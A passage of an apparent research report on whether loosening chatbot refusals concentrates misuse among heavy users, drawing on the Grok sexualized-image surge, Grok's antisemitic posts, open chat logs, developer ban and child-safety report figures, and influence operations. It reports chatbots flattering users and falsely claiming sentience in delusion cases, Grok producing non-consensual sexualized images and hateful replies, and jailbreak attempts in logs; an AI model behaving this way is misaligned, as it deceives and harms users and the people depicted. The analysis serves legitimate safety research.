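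One sample suggests that some users respond to refusals by trying again. Among people who sent risky requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, a refusal seemed to raise the chance of another message by 8 percentage points. This estimate was very uncertain, ranging from a 6-point fall to a 22-point rise, and it shrank to about 2 points when Kireyev compared only requests from different users. Kireyev attributes the apparent increase to persistent users. This fits the idea that refusals stop some people and barely affect others, but it doesn't show how many people are in each group.

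Samples with heavier use didn't consistently show weaker deterrence from refusals. In the GPT-4o sample of risky requests, which had 1.4 conversations per internet address, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 percentage points. Refusals had no clear effect in the GPT-4.1 mini sample, which had 20 conversations per address, but they reduced the chance by 13 points in a GPT-4 Turbo sample with eight per address. The samples also differed in model and date, and several people can share an address.

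Even for these collections, the results don't measure whether refusals deter serious harm. Kireyev counted a request as risky if an automated moderation score was above 0.01 on a scale that runs to 1, so many of the requests may have been harmless. The people who used these free research services were also more likely than most to be enthusiasts or testers. A developer could extend the method to test whether loosening refusals concentrates misuse. This would mean following users for a month after a request that the model refused or answered by chance, and comparing the effect on people with and without a record of harmful output. If refusals mostly stopped people without a record, loosening them would probably spread misuse to more people.

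Experiments on how people feel about refusals are less useful here. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, assigned 480 participants requests to make of a chatbot and a harmless or harmful motive for each. Participants preferred full answers whatever the motive. An answer that gave general information without usable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But participants only imagined having a harmful motive, so we can't tell whether someone who really had one would accept the vaguer answer or keep trying.

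Frequent refusals may be especially frustrating. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed each of 599 participants 18 exchanges with an AI system that refused never, occasionally or often. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. Explaining refusals increased satisfaction when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. The system refused because it lacked reliable information, not because a request was harmful. If people react similarly to safety refusals, explanations would do least to satisfy the users who are refused most often.

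Some users respond to refusals by leaving the service. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which examines refusals in conversations about mental health, some users came to accept that the chatbot was being cautious, while one switched from ChatGPT to Gemini. *Technically Love* (2026) found that Reddit users often complained when companion chatbots seemed to tighten their limits on sexual or violent roleplay, and many asked for or recommended services with looser rules. People who discuss a chatbot on Reddit are probably more attached to it than most users, and someone who stopped using it without much caring would have had little reason to post. Neither study shows what proportion of users leave, or whether the heaviest users are the most likely to.

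## What happened when Grok edited images of real people with few limits

Most chatbots answer in private, so outsiders can't tell how many people misuse them or how often. Grok, made by Musk's company xAI, also answers in public when someone tags its account on X. In the winter of 2025–26, people used it to make millions of sexualized pictures of others, mostly women. Several groups counted the pictures, and one also counted the people who asked for them, though only after X had tightened the limits. Many people took part, but a few accounted for a large share of the cases.

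### How the surge began and how X responded

With one reply to a stranger's photo on X, a user could have Grok edit the photo and post the result in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that someone who wanted a sexualized picture of a real person previously had to find a tool, upload a photo, make the picture in private and publish it elsewhere.

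The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X for the start of the trend and found that the first recent request Grok fulfilled came from a Canada-based account on 17 December 2025. On 27 December, a user in South-East Asia asked Grok to reduce the clothing in pictures that several other people had posted. By 30 December there were hundreds of such requests. The Independent dates the launch of the image-editing feature to 29 December, so a few people were getting these edits before the launch.

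Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used data from Tweet Binder, an analytics company, to count Grok's images. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many.

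X first responded by acting against users' accounts. On 3 January it warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content could lose their accounts and face legal consequences, but it announced no changes to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). In India, X blocked 3,500 posts and deleted 600 accounts after the government complained, according to government sources cited in NDTV's *X Blocks Posts, Deletes Accounts In Big Move Over Grok Obscenity*.

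On 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers (Conger and colleagues give the date as 8 January). On 14 January, it announced technical measures to stop anyone, including subscribers, from using the account to put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither restriction covered Grok's own app and website. These could still produce images of full nudity and sexual acts, according to *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that audits algorithms.

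The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X in early 2026. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) was published that December, the same week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

### How many of the images were sexualized

Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. At least 41% were sexualized images of women. If the same share held for all 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days, about 1.8 million were sexualized images of women.

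The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in the 11 days from 29 December. It counted an image as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 images (65%) met this definition, which implies about three million in total. The sample also included 101 sexualized images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because that estimate rests on only 101 images, the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000 by chance alone.

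For AI Forensics' first report, *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected the earliest sample, 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, and used Google's Gemini model to describe each one. About 53% showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

The percentages differ partly because the 41% leaves out men and is deliberately conservative, while the 65% includes men and children. Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexualized images an hour on 5 and 6 January, as reported in The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). That is about 160,000 a day, similar in scale to the average of 200,000 estimated by Conger and colleagues. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, also cites a much lower figure of about one non-consensual image a minute on 31 December, from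 the AI detection company Copyleaks, which counted only the images in the stream it observed.

None of the three large samples established whether the people in the pictures had consented, so a woman who asked Grok to show her in a bikini counts the same as one whose photo a stranger altered. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of the replies mentioning Grok came from someone other than the original poster. That figure covers every kind of request, including questions, but it suggests that few people were editing pictures they had posted themselves.

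By 13–14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. AI Forensics took this as a sign that X had added some safeguards. X didn't announce its technical measures until 14 January, so it may have introduced some of them earlier. The paywall and fading interest could also have contributed.

### Who asked for images before the restrictions

The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's dataset came from 8,500 users, an average of 2.4 each. Many people therefore took part, but the most active 1%, or 85 users, could have requested anywhere from 1% of the images, if everyone requested the same number, to 58%, if everyone else requested only one. About half of the images showed nobody in minimal attire, so the sexualized images may have come from a smaller group.

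The scale of the surge suggests that many newcomers took part. Oh found that the five other leading websites for such pictures averaged 79 new images an hour. Even if 79 was the figure for each site rather than the total, Grok produced about 17 times as many as all five combined. Existing users of those sites would have had to make far more images to account for the difference. Some probably did make more, since Grok was free and quick, but it is more likely that many people who had never looked for such a site joined in once the tool appeared under ordinary photos on X.

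The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a non-profit that investigates online abuse, looked at individual accounts. CIR's *Grok'd* describes 1,625 requests for abusive images from one hour on 7 January, two days before the paywall. About 72% concerned women, and nearly all of those were sexualized. CIR reports that prolific posters were responsible for "substantive proportions" of the abuse. It lists the locations it could find for the 20 most active accounts and says that six of the accounts had joined X in 2025. But it doesn't say how many requests any of the accounts made, so we can't tell what share came from the 20.

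An hour is also too short to identify the heaviest users reliably. Someone who makes 40 requests in one sitting can be among the heaviest users for that hour and make no requests for the rest of the month. CIR found the requests by searching for keywords, so it may have missed users who worded theirs unusually. More than half of the requests contained similar or repeated language, which could mean that a few accounts pasted the same prompt repeatedly or that many people copied a prompt they had seen on X.

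### Who asked for images after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues provide much better evidence on individual users. They study non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII), AI-generated sexualized images of real people, made or shared without their consent. X turned down their request for research data, so they used ten of their own accounts to collect Grok's latest public replies at random times from 19 February to 27 March 2026. This gave them about two million conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the images in 50,041 of those were still available.

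An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for NSII and received it. The researchers had only one person review all of these, to limit how many people had to see the material, and that person confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the image conversations. The count may therefore reflect one reviewer's judgment of what is intimate. A check of 200 conversations suggested that the model had missed few real cases.

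The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, or 4.2% of the 19,998 who had asked Grok for any image.

| Users | Number of users | Confirmed cases | Share of cases | Average cases per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine most active | 9 | 309 | 20% | 34 |
| Other repeat requesters | 161 | 548 | 36% | 3.4 |
| One case only | 669 | 669 | 44% | 1 |
| Total | 839 | 1,526 | 100% | 1.8 |

About 80% of the users had only one case, but the 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of all cases. The nine most active users accounted for a fifth, so banning them before their first request would still have left four-fifths of the cases. Repeat requesters contributed a substantial share throughout the five weeks.

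Here too, some of the images may have been consensual, because in 57 cases the users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding these cases would hardly change how concentrated the misuse is. Even if all 57 came from the nine most active users, those users would still account for 17% of the remaining cases.

In the same data, misuse looks far more concentrated among all 19,998 users who asked for an image than among the 839 with a confirmed case. The top 1% of the larger group is 200 users instead of nine, and they made 58% of the cases. The Gini coefficient for the larger group is at least 0.97, compared with at least 0.39 for the smaller one.

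Requests were less concentrated among victims than among users. About 86% of the conversations targeted only one person each, and the two most frequently named celebrities appeared in only 28 conversations each. About 23% of the people targeted seemed to be private individuals, but that figure is rough because the model used to classify people's public roles was right only 52% of the time.

Fontana and colleagues count conversations, and users often edited pictures step by step, for example by changing someone's clothes and then their pose. A user with 34 cases may have targeted 34 people once each or returned to the same few pictures many times. The researchers don't report which the nine most active users did.

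### Whether heavy requesters were just heavy users of Grok

Some people ask Grok for far more images than others, so they have more opportunities to ask for NSII. Fontana and colleagues don't report how unevenly users made ordinary image requests, which would be the best comparison.

The totals nevertheless suggest that volume is only part of the explanation. If every image request were equally likely to be for NSII, at a rate of 3.05%, the nine most active users would have needed about 10,100 image conversations in the sample to reach 309 cases. That is a fifth of all the image conversations, or about 30 a day for each of the nine, which is possible but unlikely. These users probably asked for NSII in a much larger share of their requests than other users did, as the argument from uneven demand predicts.

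*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) gives a rough baseline for ordinary use, based on 169,137 public requests to Grok from March to May 2025, most of them for information, fact-checking or debate. About 77% of users made only one request, close to the 80% of NSII requesters with only one case. But the most active 1% of users made 8.6% of the ordinary requests, while the nine most active NSII requesters, also about 1% of their group, accounted for 20% of cases. NSII requests therefore seem to have been more concentrated among the heaviest users than ordinary requests were.

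That comparison could mislead, because Bobek and colleagues studied an earlier period, when Grok had just begun replying on X. Their sample may also have included a smaller fraction of each user's requests, which tends to hide heavy users.

Grok's heavy users were not especially influential. People who asked Grok more than once had slightly more followers than those who asked once, and were slightly more likely to have a verified account (13% compared with 11%). The median reply from Grok got 44 views and no likes or reposts. Edited images may have attracted more attention than answers to questions, and even a reply with few views can hurt the person in the picture, especially if it appears under their own post.

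### How the restrictions may have changed who was left

Fontana and colleagues' data begin more than a month after X restricted Grok, so they can't show whether weak limits had concentrated NSII among heavy users. Testing that would require comparing the heaviest users' share of NSII in their data with the same share from late December or early January, which nobody seems to have published.

The paywall probably drove away casual users more than keen ones, since few people would subscribe to make a single picture as a joke. The technical measures may have had a similar effect, by stopping people who gave up after one refusal but not those who looked for wording that worked. CIR also points out that setting up several accounts is harder when each needs billing information. A keen user's requests would then be more likely to appear under one account. All three effects would make NSII look more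 concentrated in February and March than in early January.

Other changes would have had the opposite effect. The most eager users could make more explicit pictures in private on Grok's app or website, so some may have stopped posting requests on X. X may also have suspended some of the most prolific accounts.

Missing images add to the uncertainty. Fontana and colleagues excluded 1,436 conversations, almost as many as they confirmed as NSII, because the images were no longer available. Users may have deleted some of these images, and X may have removed others for breaking its rules. The true top share would be higher than 20% if many of the missing images were NSII from the same few accounts, and lower if they were NSII from many different people.

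The sample may also overstate the number of people who asked only once. If it included one in ten of Grok's image conversations, a user with five cases would have at most one in the sample more than 90% of the time. Some of the 669 users with one confirmed case therefore probably asked more than once. Still, hundreds of people were getting NSII from Grok even after X had limited image generation to subscribers and blocked the most obvious requests, so the restrictions hadn't limited the problem to a few determined users.

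### A loosened policy or a new feature

X introduced an editing feature with weak limits, and two days later Musk drew attention to it. The December surge, a 14-fold increase in images, reflects the feature, the weak limits and the publicity together, and it includes harmless pictures. There is no sign that xAI dropped an existing refusal just before the surge, so it is not a clear example of loosened refusals.

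Grok's limits were already weaker than those of other leading chatbots. TechSpot notes that Musk had always presented Grok as less restricted, and that xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused to make nudes but complied with requests for revealing clothes. Much of the surge therefore involved pictures that Grok's existing limits allowed.

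In the model of participation and intensity, a new feature with weak limits and the removal of a refusal affect users similarly, since both make a harmful image easier to get. But the effect of removing a refusal is easier to measure, because researchers can compare what the same users made before and after. Most users of Grok's editing feature had no comparable tool on X before it existed, so there is little to compare their later behaviour with.

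The public setting may also have drawn in more people than a private chatbot would. Anyone who saw a request could copy it under another photo, and users could mock someone in front of an audience. CIR thought the repetitive requests about men suggested pile-ons and coordinated harassment. If a private chatbot had equally weak limits, people would have to learn elsewhere what it could do, and nobody else would see the results unless users shared them. Fewer people might therefore take part, and heavy users might account for a larger share of the misuse.

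CIR notes that there had been far less visible abuse of ChatGPT and Google's image model Nano Banana, which have stricter safeguards. This is some evidence that refusals prevent casual misuse. But neither tool posts its pictures publicly by default, so abuse would be harder to see even if it were common.

X's restrictions in January could provide a better test than the launch. Paying users could still use Grok's account from 9 to 13 January, before X announced the technical measures, and they faced stricter refusals after 14 January. X could count each paying account's harmful images in both periods, provided that it knows exactly when each measure took effect and excludes people who subscribed or cancelled in between. If the top accounts' share rose when refusals became stricter, the refusals had mainly stopped casual users, which would count against the prediction that loosening refusals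 concentrates misuse.

### Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

An earlier episode is closer to a loosened policy, because Grok's instructions changed without a new feature. On the night of 7 July 2025, a software update accidentally restored old instructions, according to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update stayed live for 16 hours. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI blamed lines stating that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and should reply "just like a human".

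Grok then praised Hitler and suggested that a Jewish surname made someone likelier to spread hate online. X removed some of the posts several hours later, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*. xAI said the instructions had made Grok susceptible to users' "extremist views". If so, most of the hateful replies would have gone to hostile users, and a few persistent users could have prompted a large share of them. But no one seems to have published a count of the users who prompted these replies.

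The largest relevant dataset contains little from the 16-hour episode. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected 182,707 public conversations involving Grok from March to October 2025. During July they reduced their sampling to about 150 conversations every six hours, so about 400 would come from those 16 hours. The dataset also lacks posts that X deleted before the collection.

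Across the period, software flagged 366 of Grok's replies as toxic, or 0.09%. Most contained obscenities or casual insults. It classified none as an attack on someone's identity, so either the dataset missed the worst July posts or the software failed to recognize them. Migliarini and colleagues found that users usually prompted the toxic replies, either by asking Grok to play a character or by writing in a hostile tone that Grok copied. This fits xAI's explanation, but the researchers don't report how many users were responsible.

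Other researchers could find out for the posts that are still online, because the dataset includes the identifiers needed to retrieve them from X, along with the accounts that wrote the prompts. Only X and xAI are likely to have records of the posts that X deleted in July.

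## Who produces harmful output in private chatbots

There appears to be no published estimate of how much of any private chatbot's harmful output comes from its heaviest users. Grok's public replies can be counted, but outsiders studying private chatbots have to rely on conversations that users agreed to share and on what developers choose to publish. Neither source reliably shows how much harmful material each person produced.

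### What open chat logs record about users

WildChat is a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, from people who got free access in exchange for permission to share their conversations. Each conversation comes with a code for the network address the user connected from. Someone who switches between home and office can have two codes, and everyone in a student dormitory may share one.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with chats from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. To exclude shared networks, they dropped addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, and those with more than 161 conversations. This removed 3,099 addresses, fewer than 0.2% of the total, but 677,000 conversations, or about 21%. If each of those addresses was one person, the top 0.2% of users had about a fifth of all conversations, but the true share is lower if most were shared networks.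 A study of harmful conversations would also have to decide whether to count such addresses as individual users, and they would affect its estimate of the heaviest users' share the most.

Some of WildChat's heaviest users are automated programs. The later data contain huge spikes of near-identical prompts for tasks such as translation, so Hicke and Tomlinson analysed only conversations from before September 2024. Even the earlier data include far more frequent, skilled users than Copilot's, so the share of harmful output that comes from WildChat's heaviest users might not apply to an ordinary chatbot.

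Hicke and Tomlinson didn't examine harmful content, but a researcher with the complete WildChat collection could count how many harmful conversations came from the top 1% of addresses, with and without the doubtful addresses.

Copilot's records, which identify users more reliably through logins and cookies, help show whether casual users become heavy ones, a question the model of participation and intensity left open. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 people for up to six months in 2024. Those who went on to use Copilot on many days already behaved differently in their early chats. Individuals changed little over time, while the overall mix of uses changed about three times as much, mainly because newcomers differed from earlier users. If misuse follows the same pattern, looser refusals would mostly affect who takes part and would turn few curious people into habitual offenders. But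 Hicke and Tomlinson studied ordinary tasks and did not examine how people respond to a change in the rules.

A second collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, can't show what share the heaviest users account for because it doesn't identify users. It contains a million conversations from April to August 2023, mostly from people trying out and comparing models. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, examined its 777,453 English conversations. OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged 3.65% of users' messages, most for sexual content. Zeng and colleagues warn against treating such rates as typical of deployed chatbots. The flags they counted were on users' messages, so they don't show whether the model complied.

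Repetition in these chats could come from a few heavy users or many casual ones. Zeng and colleagues found that 37.4% of flagged messages were exact copies of earlier ones. The 6,403 messages flagged as jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules, contained only 2,199 different texts. A text could appear 20 times because one tester pasted it into 20 models or because 20 people copied it from a website.

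Comparing a strict model with a permissive one can mislead. In the same data, the share of conversations in which the moderation tool flagged a user's message as harassment or hate ranged from 0.54% for an early Claude model to 7.21% for a small open model. Most of this gap was already present in users' first messages, before the model had replied. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models attracted different people. A permissive chatbot could therefore have more misuse, or more concentrated misuse, because of who chooses it. A rule change within one service would be a better test.

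### What OpenAI loosened in 2025

OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 looks like such a change. It allowed erotica and gore in "appropriate contexts" without a warning, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Eases Content Restrictions For ChatGPT With New 'Grown-Up Mode'*. Heise's *Model Specs* reported that OpenAI had also recently removed the messages that told users they were entering sensitive territory.

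Alongside the new text of the Model Spec, OpenAI published early results on how well its models followed it. The models did much better on a set of difficult test prompts than its best system from May 2024. Like Meta's prevalence figures, these results depend on the current rules, so they can't show whether the models produced more of what the old rules prohibited. OpenAI gave no misuse figures, and it doesn't seem to have published any after loosening its image rules in March 2025 either.

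The closest thing to a before-and-after count is the number of reports OpenAI sends to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for suspected child sexual abuse material. *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* gives the figures for 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives those for 2026.

| First half of | Reports | Pieces of content |
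|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

Both loosenings happened in the first half of 2025, when the amount of reported content was 23 times that of a year earlier. But OpenAI hadn't loosened its rules on child abuse. A spokesperson attributed the increase partly to new features that let people upload images and partly to the growing popularity of its products. ChatGPT had four times as many weekly users in August 2025 as a year before, which could explain only part of the increase.

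According to a summary of Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, the "content" in these reports includes both uploads and requests, so an uploaded file can count even if the model produces nothing. The reports also don't show how many people were involved, because OpenAI may submit several about the same user or item.

ChatGPT's planned adult mode would have been a cleaner test, because OpenAI would have allowed one kind of content for one group of users from a known date. Sam Altman defended the plan against critics (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). OpenAI postponed the launch twice before shelving the plan.

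The Next Web reported that one obstacle was technical. Models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. Loosening one refusal can thus loosen others, so a count of misuse after such a change would have to include content the developer did not mean to allow. The company's age estimates were also wrong for about one user in ten. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that the feature still had no launch date and that the existing limits on erotica still applied. Misuse before and after the change therefore cannot be compared.

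### What the ban figures count

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* gives the company's figure for the second half as 1.45 million. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts (Anthropic, 2026), more than sixteen times as many as a year earlier.

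These figures don't show how many people produced harmful output. Anthropic's published total also includes bans for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from countries where it doesn't offer the service. The increase could reflect more users, better detection or more people opening new accounts after a ban. Some bans were mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans.

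Even a complete breakdown by reason would measure participation at best, because it wouldn't show how much each banned account had produced.

A single operator can also hold thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resell access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account. Counting each account as a separate user would make these three companies look like thousands of fairly active users. The companies wanted Claude's answers to train their own models, but people seeking harmful content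 could also spread their requests across many accounts.

Anthropic's breakdown of its child-safety reports shows that they have little to do with the model's output. Of the 15,079 reports it sent to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, 12,614 (84%) came from matching files against fingerprints of known abuse images. The matched files were mostly existing pictures that users uploaded.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page doesn't list the number of banned accounts, but *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes the behaviour OpenAI bans people for. Some users upload abuse images as part of a sexual roleplay, while others press the model to write abusive stories about children. Such users might try repeatedly, but the description doesn't show how much of the total they account for. Google's figures are even less informative here because, as Ars Technica noted, the company publishes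 its number of NCMEC reports without saying what share relates to AI.

### A few operators who may do great harm

Developers describe individual operators in their reports on organized misuse. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. The Iranian network used seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

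The Russian operators ran a front organization in Latin America called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the center hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. These employees' original research made up much of what the center published. The operators used ChatGPT to help create fake leaked documents, and they mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region.

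Neither campaign depended on large amounts of forbidden output. One person with a chatbot could write 100 articles in a few days. The Russian accounts seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI also found that false stories seemed to reach more people through established news outlets than through fake social media accounts. The harm the operators did therefore depended more on persuading editors than on generating many texts.

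Concentration of severity means that a few people's outputs cause most of the harm, however many outputs there are. Suppose 1,000 users each make one mildly harmful item, and one operator makes five items that each do 1,000 times as much damage. The operator produces 0.5% of the volume and 83% of the harm. A developer would have good reason to look for this operator, even though banning five of the other users would achieve almost nothing. The person accused of the Tumbler Ridge killings would also count as only one account in a total of bans.

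Severe harm by a few operators doesn't support the prediction that looser refusals would concentrate misuse. Many of their requests look like office work, which a strict model would probably do too. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT to extract usernames, format worksheet data and polish work reports, as well as write social media posts. Refusals can still block more obviously harmful requests. In an earlier case, ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported that the same user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. Those requests helped OpenAI recognize a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort. For such users, a record of apparently harmless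 requests may help investigators more than another refusal would.

OpenAI's case studies are a poor sample of misuse in general because its investigators look for organized campaigns. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), for example, describes accounts that promoted a supposed community of experts. Someone who makes one degrading picture of a classmate would never appear in such a report. Parameter reported that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since its threat reports began in 2024. The case studies do not give the number of harmful outputs from each network or from everyone else who misused ChatGPT, so they cannot be used to calculate a top share.

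Limited staff may narrow the selection further. OpenAI plans to detect safety problems automatically and pass only serious misuse and critical risks to a small team of human reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with disturbing messages. User reports may not make up for this. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers posing as a 13-year-old reported 20 harmful answers from ChatGPT and got one reply in two weeks, though OpenAI could have reviewed the others without replying.

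A developer also sees only part of what an operator does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use several companies' models at different stages. An operator who seems to make little use of OpenAI's models may therefore still be a heavy user of AI overall.

### Heavy users harmed by their own chats

Some heavy users are harmed by the output they receive. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the chats of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that they had experienced psychological harm. The logs contain 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. The researchers used an AI model to sort the messages by theme and checked a sample by hand.

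Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots flattered or agreed with them excessively in more than 80% of replies and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. If chatbots wrote half of all the messages, they sent roughly 40,000 messages falsely suggesting sentience to 19 people. A count of harmful outputs could therefore show extreme concentration among heavy users, but the users who received the most would need help more than punishment.

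We can't tell from these logs how often heavy use leads to delusions. Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm, some of them through a support group, and excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. They had no comparison group of people who chatted as much without harm. Olsen and colleagues searched a large sample of psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. Their sample didn't rely on volunteers, but the count doesn't show whether those patients chatted more than others.

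It is also unclear whether certain topics lengthen conversations or long conversations lead to those topics. Messages expressing romantic interest tended to come before much longer exchanges. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may encourage excessive use or result from it, and that safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on. OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for under-18s now avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026).

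In some of these cases, the developer could have spotted the problem automatically. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the chats of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT convinced over nearly a month that the fate of the world depended on him. Adler ran OpenAI's own safety tools on the transcripts, which total more than a million words, and the tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages (*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler 2025). Because he ran them afterwards, the results show what the tools could detect, not what OpenAI knew at the time.

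Loosened refusals are probably not the main cause of this harm. ChatGPT flattered Brooks without his having to get past a refusal. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI released an overly agreeable version of ChatGPT in 2025 although the team responsible for its tone had warned that something was wrong. Employees said good performance figures had outweighed the team's concerns. Refusals matter more when a user asks about suicide. The family of Adam Raine, who died at 16, alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods with him more than 200 times. A stricter policy might have affected every one of those exchanges, so a looser policy on suicide could plausibly increase harmful output most among people who keep coming back.

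Larger studies have looked at heavy use in general. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. In the month-long study, people who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants largely chose how long to chat, so lonely people may have chatted more. To test whether chatting more makes people lonelier, researchers would have to limit the chat time of a randomly chosen group.

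## Who leaves, arrives or moves when rules or bans change

The heaviest users' share of harmful content can rise even if none of them posts more, because other people may leave or new heavy users may arrive. Rule changes often lead some people to leave in protest, some to return after an amnesty, and others to move to a different service, account or tool. Moving in this way is known as displacement.

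### How the top share changes when nobody behaves differently

Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts. Ten post ten hateful items each, 100 post one each and 890 post none, so the ten heavy users produce half of the hate. If half of the occasional posters leave, the heavy users' share rises to 67%. If instead everyone stays and an amnesty brings back ten more heavy users, the heavy users' share also rises to 67%.

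If the measure of concentration covers all accounts, it can also change when harmless users leave. Suppose ten of 1,000 accounts post half the hate, in equal amounts. If 500 people who never post hate leave, those ten accounts still post half of it, but the top 1% now consists of five accounts instead of ten, so its share falls from 50% to 25%.

Newcomers can change a platform's average, as they did on Bluesky, a rival to X. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues, 2025) found that English fell from 43% to 30% of posts after Bluesky opened to the public on 6 February 2024. English speakers were posting about as much as before, but a wave of Japanese newcomers had raised the share of posts in Japanese from 14% to 44%.

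The same effect can make users look more active than they were. In February 2020, Reddit stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, from posting there, and many moved to a website that the forum's moderators had set up. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) compared the 120 days before the move with the 120 days after it. Average posts per user rose from 37 to 73.

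However, the move had not made people post more. The researchers found 8,651 usernames on both sites, and these users had already averaged 127 posts each on Reddit. Those who moved were mostly the most active members, and the typical matched user posted about 43% less after the move.

The most active quarter of the matched users cut their posting by about 75%, while the least active quarter roughly doubled theirs. Some of this contrast would probably have appeared without a move, because people selected for being unusually active in one period tend to be less active afterwards. Still, there is no sign that the move led the most active users to post more.

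### Who left X after 2022

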